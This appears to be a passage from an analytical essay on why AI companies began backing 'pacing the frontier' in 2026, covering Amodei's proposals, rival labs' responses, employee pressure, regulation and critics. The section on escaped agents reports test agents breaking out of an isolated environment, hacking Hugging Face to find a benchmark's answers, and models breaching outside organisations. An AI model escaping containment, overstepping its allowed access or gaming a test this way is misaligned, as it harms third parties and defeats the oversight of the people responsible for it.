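Even so, the letter is some evidence against the expectation that AI researchers would treat safety advocates as enemies. One of the two non-profits that helped to organise it was Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter nine months after that dispute became public.

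OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more urgent in a podcast the same day, saying society might need time to adapt to what AI could already do. Meta declined to comment.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

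On 12 September Amodei said that the time had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models, while continuing to train them. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises.
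- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", when the 2023 letter called for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nora Belrose had objected to a pause on similar grounds. Amodei now thought the models were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

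This argument doesn't by itself justify slowing down now, because next year's models will presumably be even better to study. Amodei gave a reason for urgency when he predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. That would leave little time for study, but the case for slowing down now is much weaker if he is wrong by several years.

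Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". He then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public is much less than Amodei wanted, since the agents that caused trouble in July were running in a company's internal tests. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg, the exception, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat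 reported.

OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before Amodei's essay, according to Reuters. It had preferred federal to state rules for years, but had previously offered to cooperate voluntarily instead of asking for binding rules.

### Escaped agents and faster progress

The most obvious cause of the change was a series of accidents. In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work for the test. According to The Decoder, the models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped from their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

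METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Altman and Amodei both cited the Hugging Face attack, which understandably affected them. Safety researchers had argued for years that an AI system might pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. Now a system had done so at a company that employed some of those researchers, and the victim was another business.

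But the attack cannot explain what Anthropic wrote in June, when Amodei also announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. The first reason he gave in September was that AI was speeding up its own development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane likewise said a jump in capabilities had made the company reconsider state bills. Both companies saw this progress in their own laboratories, so it was probably the main cause for Anthropic, while the accident mattered more for OpenAI.

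### Pressure from employees

Some OpenAI employees confronted Lehane in May over the company's links to the super PAC that its president, Greg Brockman, was funding, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to the rival Guardrails Alliance.

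By early October Brockman had abandoned his plan to give Leading the Future a further $25 million. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his message to staff, in which he said the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation. Employees had warned that his donations could drive talented people to Anthropic, in leaked messages that Semafor published and Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026) summarised.

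Alexander had worried about losing the goodwill of people inside the companies. In this case, some of those people used their position to pressure an executive. Leading AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, which gives them an influence that outside campaigners lack. Amodei says Anthropic deliberately uses this influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and claims that those companies then become more interested in it. His account makes his own company look good, but the Brockman affair suggests that researchers do have this kind of influence.

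### Fear of harsher laws

A company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general said were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Democrats will take over Congress in January, and many of them want stricter rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders paid "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is" (*OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026).

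This probably explains some of the enthusiasm since the election, but less of what happened in June and July, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House was still trying to override state laws. Even then, the companies could see the polls, so fear of voters may have played a part throughout.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics said Anthropic wanted to slow its rivals and impress investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. He thought Amodei's concern might well be genuine but did not want the industry to police itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, however, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call in June was sincere.

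Amodei (2026) partly answers Karpf in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The essay calls for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only the leading developers and let officials block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This is stricter than SB 1047, which Anthropic had declined to endorse formally two years earlier, and close to the licensing that Altman had asked for in 2023.

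Amodei also wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If the leading company finished such a model every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three quarters of that time, which is a heavy burden. Start-ups far behind the frontier would not have to wait at all, so this proposal does not fit the charge that he wants to crush small competitors.

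A subtler version of the charge does apply. If every leading company has to wait, the leader keeps its place and can spend less on staying there. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a benefit, and it is one, because companies are more likely to accept a rule that doesn't ruin them. But such a rule could also make it harder for a new company to catch up. We cannot tell from the proposal whether Amodei is sincere, because someone acting out of self-interest could have written the same thing.

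### Whether advocates persuaded them

The safety movement supplied many of the ideas. Evaluators such as METR came out of it, and Amodei had worked on the risks of AI since 2016. But the movement's arguments were available well before 2023, and they had little effect on OpenAI during the retreat. The company came to support restraint after its own systems frightened people. Years of argument had probably prepared its employees to see the July attack as a warning about AI, when they might otherwise have seen only a security lapse.

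The claim about lost allies therefore looks wrong as a general rule. Some companies opposed the movement's bills, but the calls of 2023 did not make a later alliance impossible. Gentler advocacy might have won OpenAI's support sooner. The July letter is some evidence for this, because many people who signed its request for tools to pace AI would not have signed a call for a pause.

### What each company has promised

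Praise for an essay costs a company nothing, so it helps to look at what the companies have undertaken to do.

- Anthropic has given METR access to its systems. It has put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable.
- OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors for limited periods or projects.
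- Google, Meta and xAI have signed the voluntary White House accord of September, as have Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most substantial. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or the models' design. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions.

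OpenAI kept more control over its outside assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research will stay for four months, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI can withhold information from it and choose which employees it may interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised in September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thought Anthropic had not given full employee-like access either, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

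The delay in training is a real disadvantage for Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Diario TI reports that he described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and OpenAI kept releasing models too.

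None of this binds a company as a law would. Anthropic could end its waiting period at any time, as it ended its earlier pledge to pause. Amodei seems to agree, since he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The rules companies cannot drop are those that states have passed, such as SB 53.

### Who still opposes restraint

Not everyone in the industry supports Amodei. Leading the Future still opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", Reuters reported in October, and Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm had given it $50 million. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* describes another disagreement, over open models. After the Hugging Face attack, some prominent people in the industry argued for more open models, though a waiting period would be hard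 to enforce on a model that anyone can copy.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei had thought hard about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious worry about any agency that can block a model, particularly under a president who wants companies to depend on his favour. Courts and published criteria would reduce the danger, but Amodei has not yet proposed specific thresholds.

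Others think there is much less to restrain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared them to a cat, according to To Vima. If he is right, the companies are slowing down to avoid a danger their present methods cannot produce. But his argument does not rule out attacks like the one in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face without needing human-level intelligence.

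The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. There are some grounds for this view because Amodei, though he wants a safety agreement with China, also wants to deny Chinese companies advanced chips so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown.
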